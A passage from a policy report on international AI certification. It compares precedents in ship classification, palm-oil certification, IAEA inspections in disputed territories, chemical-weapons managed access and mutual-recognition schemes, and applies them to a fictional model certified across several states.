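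France's Cour de cassation (2019) had set a different limit in a case over the tanker *Prestige*, which broke up off Spain. The French state was suing the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime rulings, the court held that a society could rely on the flag state's immunity when it issued statutory certificates for that state, but not when it classed the ship for the owner. The Bureau could not rely on that immunity because France was suing over its classification work.

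#### What this means for AI auditors

An EU court would probably treat a private AI auditor working under a government licence like RINA. The licence alone would not protect the auditor if the developer hired it under an ordinary contract and the government wrote the standard. The same would apply to the licensed verifiers in the draft Great American AI Act if developers hired them.

An auditor would have a better claim to immunity if the government gave it powers of its own, such as authority to order a company to shut down a model. Vague standards could also give it an argument for immunity. Panama interpreted the technical rules for RINA, whereas an AI auditor may have to decide for itself what "adequate safeguards" means. That alone should not make its work sovereign, since doctors and accountants also exercise judgement.

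The ruling is also limited in reach. RINA could be sued in Italy because it was based there. Someone harmed in Portugal by an American auditor's mistake would first have to show that a Portuguese court could hear the case, and American courts do not have to follow the EU court's reasoning.

Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful and gives a foreign buyer some recourse. The buyer would have less recourse against AISI or CAISI, which, as government bodies, have a stronger claim to immunity. But a private auditor exposed to large claims might charge more or avoid the most dangerous models, which most need auditing.

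### Palm oil's rival certificates

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) is a private association whose members include growers, manufacturers, retailers and campaign groups. It is registered in Zurich, with main offices in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to RSPO's *Certified sustainable palm oil market share signals potential*. Indonesia and Malaysia, which produce most of the world's palm oil, later set up their own state schemes, ISPO and MSPO.

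The schemes' rules differ most in their source. Since 2018 RSPO has banned growers from clearing forests with high carbon stocks or high conservation value, even where national law allows it. ISPO consists largely of requirements in Indonesian law, so a grower that obeys the law already meets most of them. Malaysia's scheme applies one national standard to every kind of grower and requires an audit by an independent third party.

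| | RSPO | ISPO | MSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Private international association | Indonesian state | Malaysian national body |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes, with processors to follow by 2027 | Yes |
| Certified area | 5.2 million hectares in 23 countries (2024) | 7.21 million hectares (July 2025) | Over 5 million hectares (2024, by subtraction) |
| Main use | Sales to buyers that demand proof of sustainability | Legal compliance; other markets | Legal compliance; other markets; some tariff cuts |

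The RSPO figure comes from RSPO's *Impact Report 2024* (2024), and the ISPO figure comes from Palm Oil Magazine's *Musim Mas Accelerates ISPO Certification for Independent Smallholders* (2025). According to Food Ingredients First's *ISPO leads global palm oil certification as EUDR compliance challenges remain* (2024), ISPO covered only 5.68 million hectares in August 2024, when the two countries had together certified more than 11 million. The columns cannot be added together because many plantations hold two certificates.

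#### The producers' case

Producers argue that a private body abroad should not decide how Indonesians and Malaysians may use their land. Indonesia's parliament has weighed forests against jobs and exports, so when an RSPO rule forbids what the law permits, foreign buyers can appear to be overruling parliament. The main association of Indonesian growers left RSPO in 2011 and backed the government's scheme.

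They also say foreign standards suited large companies. A family with two hectares may lack clear title to its land and cannot spread the cost of an audit over a large harvest. MSPO's *Malaysia's Sustainable Palm Oil Standard for Today's World* makes fairness to such growers part of the scheme's purpose, saying its rules apply at every level, "not selectively".

The complaint about smallholders had some merit, and RSPO has tried to address it with a separate standard for them and about $5.5 million in support worldwide since 2013, including $1.94 million for Indonesia, according to Palm Oil Magazine's *RSPO Highlights Certification as a Gateway to Market Access and Smallholder Empowerment* (2026). About 89,650 hectares gained certification through this work between 2018 and 2026, which is very little compared with the millions of hectares that the schemes cover. A compulsory state scheme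 does not automatically bring smallholders in either. Musim Mas, a large palm-oil company, is still guiding thousands of them through ISPO's requirements.

The argument about authority is weaker against a voluntary certificate. RSPO cannot stop anyone from planting lawfully, and a European soap maker may refuse oil from cleared forest just as it may refuse any other ingredient. But if every buyer in a market demands the same private certificate, growers have little choice but to meet its requirements.

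The state schemes also have a conflict of interest. Indonesia's industry minister said that extending ISPO should help the country keep and expand its market share (VietnamPlus, *Indonesia strengthens palm oil industry through sustainability certification*, 2026). The government needs palm-oil exports and certifies palm oil largely against its own laws, so its certificate is unlikely to reveal that those laws are too weak.

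#### Which certificate buyers accept

Michida (2023), in *Effectiveness of Self-Regulating Sustainability Standards for the Palm Oil Industry*, writes that the national schemes do not reach international markets as RSPO does. Evidensia's *Bridging palm oil sustainability standards* attributes RSPO's advantage to export buyers and investors who want proof of sustainability. The national schemes focus on smallholders and on buyers outside the supply chains of companies in rich countries.

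Governments can negotiate acceptance of their certificates, while a private scheme would have to persuade buyers. According to the Malaysian Sustainable Palm Oil (MSPO) scheme, exporters need its certificate to qualify for lower tariffs under Malaysia's trade agreement with Switzerland, Norway and their partners. Michida recommends comparing palm oil schemes systematically and bringing their rules closer together, which would make certified palm oil cheaper to buy.

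Some growers get both certificates. In June 2026, 2,266 smallholders in the Indonesian province of Jambi received RSPO and ISPO certification together, according to Utusan Malaysia's *Over 2200 Jambi Independent Oil Palm Smallholders Achieve Historic Dual RSPO* (2026). A farmer with both can meet the legal requirement at home and still sell to demanding buyers abroad.

### When competition lowers standards

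Competition is most likely to lower standards when applicants can choose the certifier and every certificate brings the same benefit. For example, before ports ranked flag states, a ship certified under lenient rules could unload at the same ports as one certified under strict rules. Lenient certification saved the owner money on repairs, while people on the coast bore much of the risk.

Something similar can happen among private schemes. Many European biofuel sellers use a certificate called ISCC to meet EU requirements. In a news item republished by the Malaysian Palm Oil Board, the campaigner Marcus Colchester estimated that about half of the palm oil RSPO members sold in Europe carried an ISCC certificate instead of an RSPO one, which he found troubling for human rights. His figure was a rough estimate from a critic, but if the law accepts either certificate, a company has little reason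 to meet the more demanding standard.

Competition can widen coverage when a new certificate reaches people the old one left out and buyers can still tell the two apart. Indonesian Sustainable Palm Oil (ISPO) brings in growers whose buyers don't ask for certification from the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), and who might otherwise have had no certificate. RSPO certification keeps its value as long as its buyers don't treat ISPO as equivalent. If they did, growers who already met RSPO's stricter rules could drop them.

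### Which conditions hold for national AI testing bodies?

| Condition | Ships | Palm oil | Government AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants can choose the assessor | Yes | Yes for private schemes; state schemes are compulsory at home | Partly: testing is mostly voluntary |
| Applicants pay the assessor | Yes | Usually | No |
| Different certificates bring the same benefit | Yes, until ports ranked flags | In some markets | No certificates yet |
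| Outsiders can check the results | Yes, in port | Partly | Rarely |

Government institutes do not lose fees when a developer goes elsewhere, so they avoid the main pressure on classification societies. But they depend on developers for access to models. A company that finds one institute too strict could give its next model to another first, and a host government could encourage this. AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 shows that access can differ between countries, though nobody has shown that AISI was excluded for being too strict.

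The pressure would grow if governments began to accept one another's assessments, as OpenAI has proposed. A developer would then need only one favourable result and could seek it wherever it was easiest to get. Moving a company's headquarters is harder than changing a ship's flag, but training or hosting a model abroad is easier than moving headquarters. Private verifiers that developers choose and pay would most closely resemble classification societies, and the licensing government would be in the position of the flag state.

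A market state would struggle to copy the ports' remedy. The Paris authorities can rate flags because they inspect thousands of ships a year, whereas an AI institute may assess only a handful of frontier models. Suppose each model an institute passed had a 7% chance of failing seriously. After ten models, the institute would still have a spotless record about half the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48), so other governments could learn little from that record. They would have to examine the institute's methods or repeat some of its tests, but a test through the public interface would have the same weakness as the port inspections of the *Erika*.

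National institutes could still widen coverage. Kenya's or Singapore's institute might test models in languages that American evaluators neglect, or examine local developers that the larger institutes don't have time to assess. Those results would add to the American or British findings without competing with them, as long as developers could not substitute a narrow local test for a full assessment. China's filing system is more like ISPO, because it is compulsory and tests services against the state's own rules.

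## How have inspectors worked where sovereignty itself was disputed?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked for decades in places where governments disagree about whose territory the inspectors are on. Its inspectors carry out safeguards, which are checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons, and its experts monitor the safety of nuclear plants. The agency kept inspecting Taiwan after it stopped recognising Taiwan's government, and since 2022 it has kept a team at a Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian troops occupy.

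### Taiwan's three-party agreement

The Republic of China, which has governed Taiwan since losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, still held China's seat at the IAEA in the autumn of 1971. Member states elected "China" to the agency's board on 27 September, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1971). Four weeks later the United Nations (1971) voted by 76 to 35 to give China's place to the People's Republic in Beijing and to expel Taipei's representatives from all related organisations. On 6 December the IAEA, Taipei and Washington signed a new inspection agreement, usually known as INFCIRC/158. Three days later the IAEA's board followed the UN's decision.

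The United States had supplied Taiwan with nuclear technology under an agreement of 1955, which gave Washington the right to check how Taiwan used it. The 1971 agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), hands that job to the agency by means of an inventory:

1. The two governments jointly notify the agency when nuclear material or equipment reaches Taiwan from the United States.
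2. Within 30 days the agency adds the items to the inventory or explains that it cannot safeguard them.
3. While an item is on the inventory, Taiwan may not use it for any military purpose, the agency may inspect it, and the United States suspends its own right to do so.
4. If the agency can no longer check an item, the item drops off the inventory and the American right revives. The agency may then give Washington what information it has.

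Plutonium joins the inventory as soon as a listed reactor produces it. Any party can leave on six months' notice, but the agreement continues to cover that plutonium until the agency releases it.

Taiwan therefore agreed to admit the inspectors, and the United States agreed to let them take its place. In effect, the agency took over a right that already belonged to the United States, a member whose status nobody disputed. This made it easier to continue the inspections when Taipei lost its seat. Beijing could have objected, since it had told the United Nations in 1972 that any multilateral treaty Taipei had signed in China's name since 1949 was "illegal and null and void". But Beijing did not join the agency until 1984, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*, and the inspections have continued since. It presumably prefers them to an unmonitored nuclear programme in Taiwan.

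The arrangement was tested again in 1979, when the United States itself switched its recognition to Beijing. Congress passed a law that kept existing agreements with Taiwan in force. Two unofficial bodies, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, sign newer ones on behalf of "the authorities" they represent. Their 2013 nuclear agreement, which the White House sent to Congress in January 2014, never refers to the authorities in Taipei as a government. It also states that it succeeds the agreement on which INFCIRC/158 depends, so the inspections did not lapse when the earlier agreement ended.

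INFCIRC/158 was written for American supplies, but Taiwan has accepted the legal fiction that all nuclear material and equipment on the island is American, wherever it came from. This widened the agreement's coverage and also let countries such as Australia and France supply Taiwan without making their own safeguards agreements with it. In 1998 the IAEA wanted to add the wider inspection powers of its Additional Protocol, which most governments accept by treaty. The agency's head of safeguards wrote to Taiwan's nuclear regulator in March, and the regulator agreed by letter in June.

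The agency is equally indirect about names. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force. A footnote to that number adds "And Taiwan, China", and another says that the names and numbers in the report imply no opinion on any territory's legal status. "Taiwan, China" is closer to Beijing's view than to Taipei's, but Taiwan has tolerated the wording. Its regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, has posted an expert to Austria since 1995 to work with the agency, and helps with routine and unannounced inspections.

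Inspections did not stop Taiwan from working towards a bomb in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1988 the deputy director of its nuclear research institute defected to the United States with evidence, and Washington made Taiwan close the research reactor at the centre of the programme. Canada had supplied the reactor, and its original inspection agreement, the IAEA's *Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969), was between the agency and Taipei alone. Taiwan gave way because it depended on the United States for its security and nuclear fuel, and no inspection agreement could have created that leverage.

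### The Zaporizhzhia plant

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. Russian troops seized it in March 2022. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, led a team across the front line to the plant that September, and the agency has kept experts there ever since.

Ukraine's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still covers the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, but no one can enter without Russia's permission. The plant's Russian-run press office says the IAEA decides who visits and when, in coordination with Russia, according to Javan Online's *توجیه گروسی در خصوص عدم محکومیت حملات اوکراین به نیروگاه زاپروژیه* (2026). Teams usually change about every two months. One arrived on 18 September 2026, and the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, expected the 37th team by the end of 18 November.

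The route to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant has become part of the dispute. At first, new teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency set out from Ukrainian-held territory and crossed the front line. A drone badly damaged one of the agency's vehicles on the way in December 2024, and fighting delayed the next team change. In March 2025 the replacements travelled through Russian-held territory for the first time. Ukraine protested that Russia had obstructed the usual route to force the agency to take this one, and that doing so violated Ukrainian sovereignty.

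Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency live at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant but have not had full access to it. In July 2023 Ukraine said Russian forces had put objects resembling explosives on the roofs of two reactor buildings. The agency requested access, inspected the roofs on 3 August and found no explosives, but it could not tell what had been there in July. Around the turn of 2024 the plant's managers kept the team out of three reactor halls for two weeks, and they have repeatedly refused access to the western parts of the turbine halls.

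#### Whose plant?

In October 2022 President Putin decreed that the Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant was Russian state property. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied in Kyiv that the agency considered it Ukrainian. The agency has kept to this wording. Its *Update 261* (2024) refers to "Ukraine's Zaporizhzhya Nuclear Power Plant". Its *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) cites a UN General Assembly resolution declaring that Russia's attempt to annex four Ukrainian regions had no legal validity, and states that the "Agency complies with this resolution."

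Russia has meanwhile brought the plant under its own law. Its nuclear regulator issued an operating licence for the first of the six reactors in December 2025. Ukraine's regulator does not recognise the licence and says that only it can authorise a restart. The Ukrainian regulator had earlier ordered all six reactors kept in cold shutdown, the safest state short of removing the fuel, but the Russian management kept at least one hotter to produce steam until April 2024. The agency reported each reactor's temperature and the Ukrainian regulator's order, so readers could see that the plant's management was disobeying the order without the agency having to punish anyone.

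#### The autumn of 2026

A shut reactor still needs electricity to cool its fuel. The Zaporizhzhia plant had ten external power lines before the war and now relies on one. On 25 November it lost that line, and therefore all outside power, for the 28th time since the invasion. Four diesel generators started automatically, and the operators later switched off two to save fuel, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026). The IAEA estimated the diesel would last more than ten days. The Russian operators said the generators were working perfectly (Deutschlandfunk's *IAEA besorgt wegen weiteren Stromausfalls am Atomkraftwerk Saporischschja*, 2026).

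The agency arranges local ceasefires here, which neither army could do alone. Both sides agree to stop firing around a damaged line long enough for crews to mend it. The Insider's *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов* (2026) reports that the eighth ceasefire took place in October, and that fighting destroyed the repaired equipment again within weeks. In late November the agency was negotiating a ninth and talking to both governments about getting diesel to the plant. It knew of no diesel deliveries there since March.

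Inspectors at the site have given Russia and Ukraine someone to deal with over the plant's power supply, and everyone else a source of information that neither government writes, though their presence has not made the plant safe.

### An airport that foreign inspectors avoid

In northern Cyprus, by contrast, non-recognition has hindered inspection. Turkey invaded in 1974, and only Turkey recognises the state that Turkish Cypriots later declared there. The Republic of Cyprus, which the rest of the world recognises, never approved the north's main airport, Ercan, for international flights, and its inspectors cannot get there. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that audits how states oversee air safety, audits only member states, and the north is not one.

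Millions of people use the airport anyway, on flights by way of Turkey. Air traffic controllers in northern and southern Cyprus both claim the right to direct aircraft in the same airspace, and they do not coordinate directly. In 2009 an English court upheld the British government's refusal to permit direct flights, because permission would have breached the Republic of Cyprus's rights under the main aviation treaty. Since 2017 passengers flying on to Britain have had to leave the aircraft in Turkey with their luggage for another security check. Britain thus relies on a check at the next airport, much as ports inspect ships whose flag states they distrust.

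The Cypriot government fears that ordinary dealings with Ercan airport would gradually lead others to treat the occupied north as a state. Ukraine had the same worry about Zaporizhzhia but wanted inspectors there, so the International Atomic Energy Agency could go in without defying the recognised government. Cyprus has not asked for inspectors at Ercan, so an outside body that goes there at the north's invitation alone is in practice taking a side, even if its report says otherwise.

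### Does the inspectors' presence help the occupier?

In June 2022, when Grossi was trying to arrange his first visit, Ukraine's nuclear company, Energoatom, objected that the trip would legitimise the occupiers and condone what they were doing. Later events give the objection some support. Russia controls who enters the plant, and the plant's press office has said it would show visitors the damage from attacks that Russia blames on Ukraine. Greenpeace argued in 2023 that the agency had too few inspectors with too little access, and risked making a dangerous situation look normal.

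Grossi replied in November 2026 that the agency is a body of inspectors, not political analysts, and must be able to verify the circumstances independently before it pronounces on them. For the same reason, the agency does not say who is attacking the plant. It condemned the killing of plant workers that month in general terms. After the November power cut, it wrote only that the line failed "reportedly due to military activity", in a statement quoted in Mediafax's *AIEA colaborează cu Rusia și Ucraina pentru un armistițiu* (2026).

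By the reasoning of a 1971 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, the agency can ask a Russian guard to open a door without accepting that Russia owns the building. The court advised that South Africa's rule over Namibia was illegal and that states must not recognise it. But it added that non-recognition should not deprive Namibians of the benefits of international cooperation, and that acts such as registering births remained valid.

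Ukraine's behaviour is probably the best evidence. It has the most to lose if the inspectors' presence strengthens Russia's claim, and it protested loudly about the route in 2025. Yet in September 2026 it joined the *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026), which thanked the agency for its continued presence. Ukraine seems to have concluded that it is better off with the inspectors inside and can still contest each concession to Russia.

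If the agency stays neutral about who fired, each army can blame the other, and the one responsible faces less pressure to stop. Inspectors stationed permanently at a site also risk losing access if they offend whoever controls it. Grossi's rule is defensible as long as the agency stays silent because it lacks evidence. It would be much less defensible if the team had the evidence and withheld it to protect its access, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

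### The elements of a status-neutral arrangement

A status-neutral arrangement lets inspection go ahead without deciding who is sovereign. The nuclear cases suggest four elements, which the airport lacks.

| Element | Taiwan | Zaporizhzhia | Ercan airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause reserving all claims | Partly: footnotes, and "the authorities" in place of "government" | Partly: the agency follows the UN resolution and calls the plant Ukrainian | None that both sides accept |
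| Guarantor | The United States | None | None for outside inspection |
| Factual mandate | How much nuclear material there is, and where | The condition of the plant, its power and its staff | No agreed inspector |
| Reports of what inspectors could not see | The agency must tell both governments if it cannot apply safeguards | Public updates that name refused areas | No international audit |

**A reservation of claims** should cover everyone's conduct, not just the inspector's wording. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has the most complete version. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlap. Under the treaty, nothing anyone does while it is in force can support or weaken a claim, and the main parties can inspect one another's stations at any time. If Russia and Ukraine had agreed to such a clause, International Atomic Energy Agency staff could have travelled to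 the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2025 through territory held by either side without affecting either country's claim. An inspector can work without full neutrality if necessary. The agency openly rejects Russia's claim to the plant, and Russia still lets it in, perhaps because it finds the inspectors useful.

**A guarantor** is an outside power that can act when inspectors cannot do their work. Under the 2013 agreement, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied if Taiwan seriously breaks the main conditions. If the IAEA stops applying safeguards for any reason, both sides must immediately arrange a replacement, and until they do, American inspectors can visit any place they need to see to account for the material. Taiwan therefore gains little by obstructing the IAEA, because American inspectors could come instead. Zaporizhzhia has no guarantor, so when fighting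 causes damage there, Grossi has to negotiate each repair with both armies.

**A factual mandate** limits inspectors to questions whose answers do not depend on who is sovereign. The IAEA judges Ukraine's plants against seven conditions for nuclear safety in wartime. One, as it reminded its board in January 2026, is that every site must have a secure power supply from the grid. Inspectors can check whether a power line is connected without settling who owns it. Questions of blame are also factual, but they are harder to answer, and wrong answers have far worse consequences.

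**Reporting what inspectors could not see** keeps readers from being falsely reassured and puts some pressure on whoever denied access. It also means saying where information came from. In October 2026 the agency reported that, according to the plant's management, the smaller tanks feeding the plant's generators were full. Naming the source let readers decide how much to trust the claim.

### A model with copies in several states

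Suppose Calder, the fictional company from Arden, keeps one copy of its model Heron at home and another in Belmar, where hospitals use it. A third copy runs in a province that Arden and its neighbour Corrin both claim, and that Corrin's army controls. A certifier wants to check all three copies.

The reservation clause is the easiest to apply here. The certifier could apply to Corrin's officials for a pass, and all three governments could agree beforehand that the application is not evidence of who owns the province or the model. This requires little, but Arden has to agree. If Arden took Corrin's pass as an insult and responded by closing its own data centre, the certifier's attempt to inspect one copy would lose it access to two.

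The Taiwanese inventory would also be useful. The certifier could list each copy by its digital fingerprint and location, and certify each one separately. If Corrin denied the certifier access, the copy there would drop off the list automatically, as a reactor would under INFCIRC/158, while hospitals served from Belmar would keep a valid certificate. As with the rule for plutonium, the list could also cover any new model made by further training a listed copy.

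But nuclear accounting works because material cannot multiply unnoticed. If 100 kilograms enter a store and inspectors later find 97, somebody has to explain the other 3. If a technician in the disputed province copies Heron onto a portable drive, however, inspectors will still find all three listed copies. An inventory of weights can show that the listed copies are the certified ones, but not that they are the only copies. A body modelled on the IAEA, which some people have proposed for AI, would have this limitation from the start.

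A certifier would also have more trouble finding a government to guarantee its access. Taiwan's reactors need new fuel, which the United States could threaten to withhold. Heron's weights do not get used up, so once Corrin has them, Calder's government has less to withhold, mainly updates and replacement chips. The United States also did not claim Taiwan for itself. In a dispute over a frontier model, the government with the most leverage may be one of the claimants, as the United States was when it cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. That government's promise to protect the certifier's access would be less reliable in the disputes where the certifier needed it.

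The factual mandate applies to only some questions about AI systems. A certifier can establish as fact whether a machine is running the certified weights with the certified filters, if it can get a trustworthy reading from the machine. Deciding whether Heron is safe enough for hospitals takes judgement, and Arden and Corrin might disagree about that even without a border dispute.

Inspectors have to visit every reactor because each has its own worn pipes and staff. AI models are easy to copy, and identical weights under identical settings should behave in much the same way wherever they run. The certifier could therefore do its difficult safety tests once, in Belmar, and go to the disputed province only to confirm that the machines there run the same model with the same safeguards. The certifier would state in its report which settings it could not check.

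This approach works only if at least one government has a copy of the AI system and lets the certifier examine it. A British certifier could not have used it with Mythos 5.1, which only US organisations had.

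## Which institutional designs could protect a certificate from a host state?

No institution can force a powerful government to open a developer's offices to foreign inspectors, but an institution can give the host more to lose by refusing or make inspection safe enough for the government to accept. Researchers and governments have proposed certifying countries instead of companies, creating an international inspectorate, having countries accept one another's tests, and having rivals inspect each other. Each proposal has a precedent in another field but leaves the host state some way to interfere.

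### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries based on whether their regulators enforce agreed minimum standards on frontier AI. Each country's regulator would still deal with developers itself, so foreigners would not normally need to see a model's internals.

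Member states would enforce the certificate through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised AI chips. Suppose Arden, the fictional home of the model Heron, lost its certificate. Hospitals in Belmar, a member state, could no longer buy Heron, and a carmaker in another country that had used Heron to design its brakes could no longer sell its cars in Belmar.

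The proposal borrows from three bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee air safety, and its founding treaty requires countries to accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country meets the minimum standards. The American aviation regulator also does its own assessments of foreign regulators, and airlines from countries that fail cannot start new routes to the United States. The International Maritime Organization audits flag states, and ports do much of the enforcement. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere are then more careful about doing business with those countries.

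Each member of an import ban has an incentive to leave enforcement to the others. Belmar, for example, would like its neighbours to boycott Heron while its own hospitals keep using it. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept buying from Arden would risk losing its own certificate. Governments usually have to act together to start enforcing a ban, but this condition would make enforcement the default unless members jointly ended it.

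This design appeals to a host state because it can sell its models abroad without showing them to foreigners. But the certificate describes Arden's regulator, so a hospital learns little from it about Heron. A government that hides a dangerous model from foreign auditors can also hide it from an organisation that audits its regulator. The proposal would let the organisation monitor companies directly, but only as a service to states that want it.

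It also leaves out AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. A host state could therefore exempt its most worrying project by moving it into a ministry.

A careful developer could lose its markets because its government failed an audit. It might then press the government to improve, as listed Chinese companies had reason to do. This pressure would be weaker in the United States, which is itself a huge market and home to the leading chip designers.

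FATF's experience suggests that members may also hesitate to punish a powerful state. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on its blacklist, although Ukraine repeatedly asked it to. FATF decides by consensus, and several members reportedly objected.

FATF handles disputed status better. It assesses "jurisdictions", and Taiwan belongs to its sister body for Asia and the Pacific as "Chinese Taipei". An AI organisation could also certify by jurisdiction, assessing whichever authority actually supervises the developers in a territory. The recognised government might still object, as Cyprus objects to ordinary dealings with the airport in the north of the island.

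### An inspectorate for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would promote research, share the benefits of AI, and check that countries follow agreed safeguards. It could grow out of the existing network of national AI institutes, starting with evaluations of frontier models and later trying out audits and inspections of data centres.

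The agency's sanction would be a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Belfield argues that chips suit this purpose better than nuclear goods. Each item that nuclear suppliers jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

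The plan assumes frontier models will keep needing more computing power. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less effective if better algorithms made large clusters of chips unnecessary, or if developers could spread training across many small sites.

Offering chips in return for inspections works only if whoever controls the chips is willing to sell them to a rival that follows the rules. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to chips, this time including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was building its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chips may therefore remain useful leverage for some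 years, but Beijing has little reason to admit inspectors if it expects Washington to withhold the chips anyway.

The threat would be weaker still against the United States. American companies design the leading chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, using Dutch machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply a country that blocked inspections, but it is hard to imagine Taiwan doing so to the country it relies on for its defence.

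#### Managed access

A host is more likely to admit inspectors if it can protect secrets that have nothing to do with their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has detailed rules for this, known as managed access. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request a "challenge inspection" of any site. The inspected state must give the team access within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, but may take several precautions:

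- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment;
- limit chemical analysis to whether particular chemicals are present;
- let inspectors pick some of the buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
- log off its computers.

If the state withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. A similar duty would have helped AISI in September 2026. The United States could have kept Mythos 5.1 from foreign testers but would have had to offer a substitute, such as letting American officials run British tests while AISI's staff watched.

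AI inspections could not simply copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, because its rule about computers would not suit them. Computers at a chemical plant may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons, but those at an AI company hold the model that the inspectors came to examine. Managed access for AI would therefore depend on technical verification methods, which might let inspectors learn about a model without learning how to build one.

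A 108-hour delay is also more serious for AI than for chemical weapons. Making chemical weapons can leave traces that are hard to clean up in that time, but a company could move a model's weights to another country in an afternoon.

During the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accused state can respond with one of its own. Inspectors instead made thousands of routine visits, which didn't require anyone to make an accusation. An AI agency would probably also do most of its useful work through scheduled or randomly selected visits. Even those need a treaty, and a host state that hasn't joined it has no obligations to the agency.

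### Accepting one another's tests

Governments can also agree to accept one another's certificates instead of creating a new inspectorate. About 30 countries do this for the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under their shared standard, the Common Criteria, a laboratory tests a product, and a government body reviews the work and issues a certificate. Other members accept it, so a Japanese manufacturer does not need a second certificate for Canada. The members also periodically check one another's certifying bodies.

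The standard has seven levels of assurance. The members used to recognise certificates up to the fourth level, but in 2014 they lowered the limit to the second, except for products tested against requirements they wrote together. Evaluators look at source code at the fourth level, but see much less of a product's design at the second. So governments have been most willing to accept foreign evaluations when these were fairly shallow or when they had agreed in detail on what to test.

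Something similar seems likely for AI. Belmar might accept Arden's finding that Heron refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests. It would have more trouble accepting a finding about Heron's internals, because that finding depends on judgement and Belmar cannot repeat it.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an American agency whose findings allies could recognise. Congress would create it by law and give it up to 30 days to review a model before release. In an emergency, the agency could check a claimed danger within 72 hours and impose a temporary order. The order would lapse if the agency didn't explain it in writing within 30 days, and courts could review the agency's actions.

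The agency would also have milder remedies than withdrawing a model worldwide. In War on the Rocks, Rasser suggests a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, restricted access for a moderate danger, and an emergency order only for an acute one. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 would have been much harder to issue under these rules, because the government would have had the burden of proof.

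Legion LegalTech, which used Anthropic's models, sued over that order on 23 June, arguing that no law authorised it. Rasser thinks that if courts extend their recent limits on executive power to AI, only clear authorisation from Congress will last.

Rasser's agency would protect a certificate from a sudden order by a cabinet secretary, but foreigners would still depend on an American body's assessment of American models. The agency's public findings could support a decision abroad, and a British hospital would know more than it did in June, though part of the agency's risk assessments would be classified.

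It is also questionable whether allies should recognise each other's security evaluations before agreeing on common test standards, as Rasser wants. The Common Criteria countries wrote the shared standard before they relied on one another's certificates. Without one, Belmar would have to accept a result without knowing whether Arden had tested for the same thing. That takes a good deal of trust, and Rasser himself says that allies are looking for ways round the United States because its export decisions have become unpredictable. However, his order would be quicker, and the network of institutes has begun joint tests that could develop into a standard.

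He would also add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan to the network. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so its expertise would be valuable, but its membership might keep China out permanently. The World Trade Organization admitted both by listing Taiwan as a separate customs territory.

### Rivals who inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil both worked on uranium enrichment in secret under military rule. In 1991, with elected governments in office, they created a joint nuclear inspectorate, ABACC. It sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, and each country fills half the seats on its governing commission. The two governments had already built some trust. Brazil's president toured a once-secret Argentine enrichment plant in 1987, and Argentina's president visited a Brazilian one the following year.

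When rival countries inspect each other, their inspectors have good reason to be thorough, because a bomb programme they missed would threaten their own cities. A government that shut out the other side's inspectors would also lose its own right to inspect. Mutual inspection therefore has some protection that no outside certifier has, because the host wants access that only its rival can grant.

But two rivals that inspect each other can agree to overlook each other's secrets, so Argentina and Brazil also signed an agreement with the IAEA, whose inspectors draw their own conclusions. Paired inspection did not remove the need for managed access. In 2004 Brazil cited trade secrets to keep the agency's inspectors from fully viewing the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, and it settled for a compromise that left much of the machinery covered.

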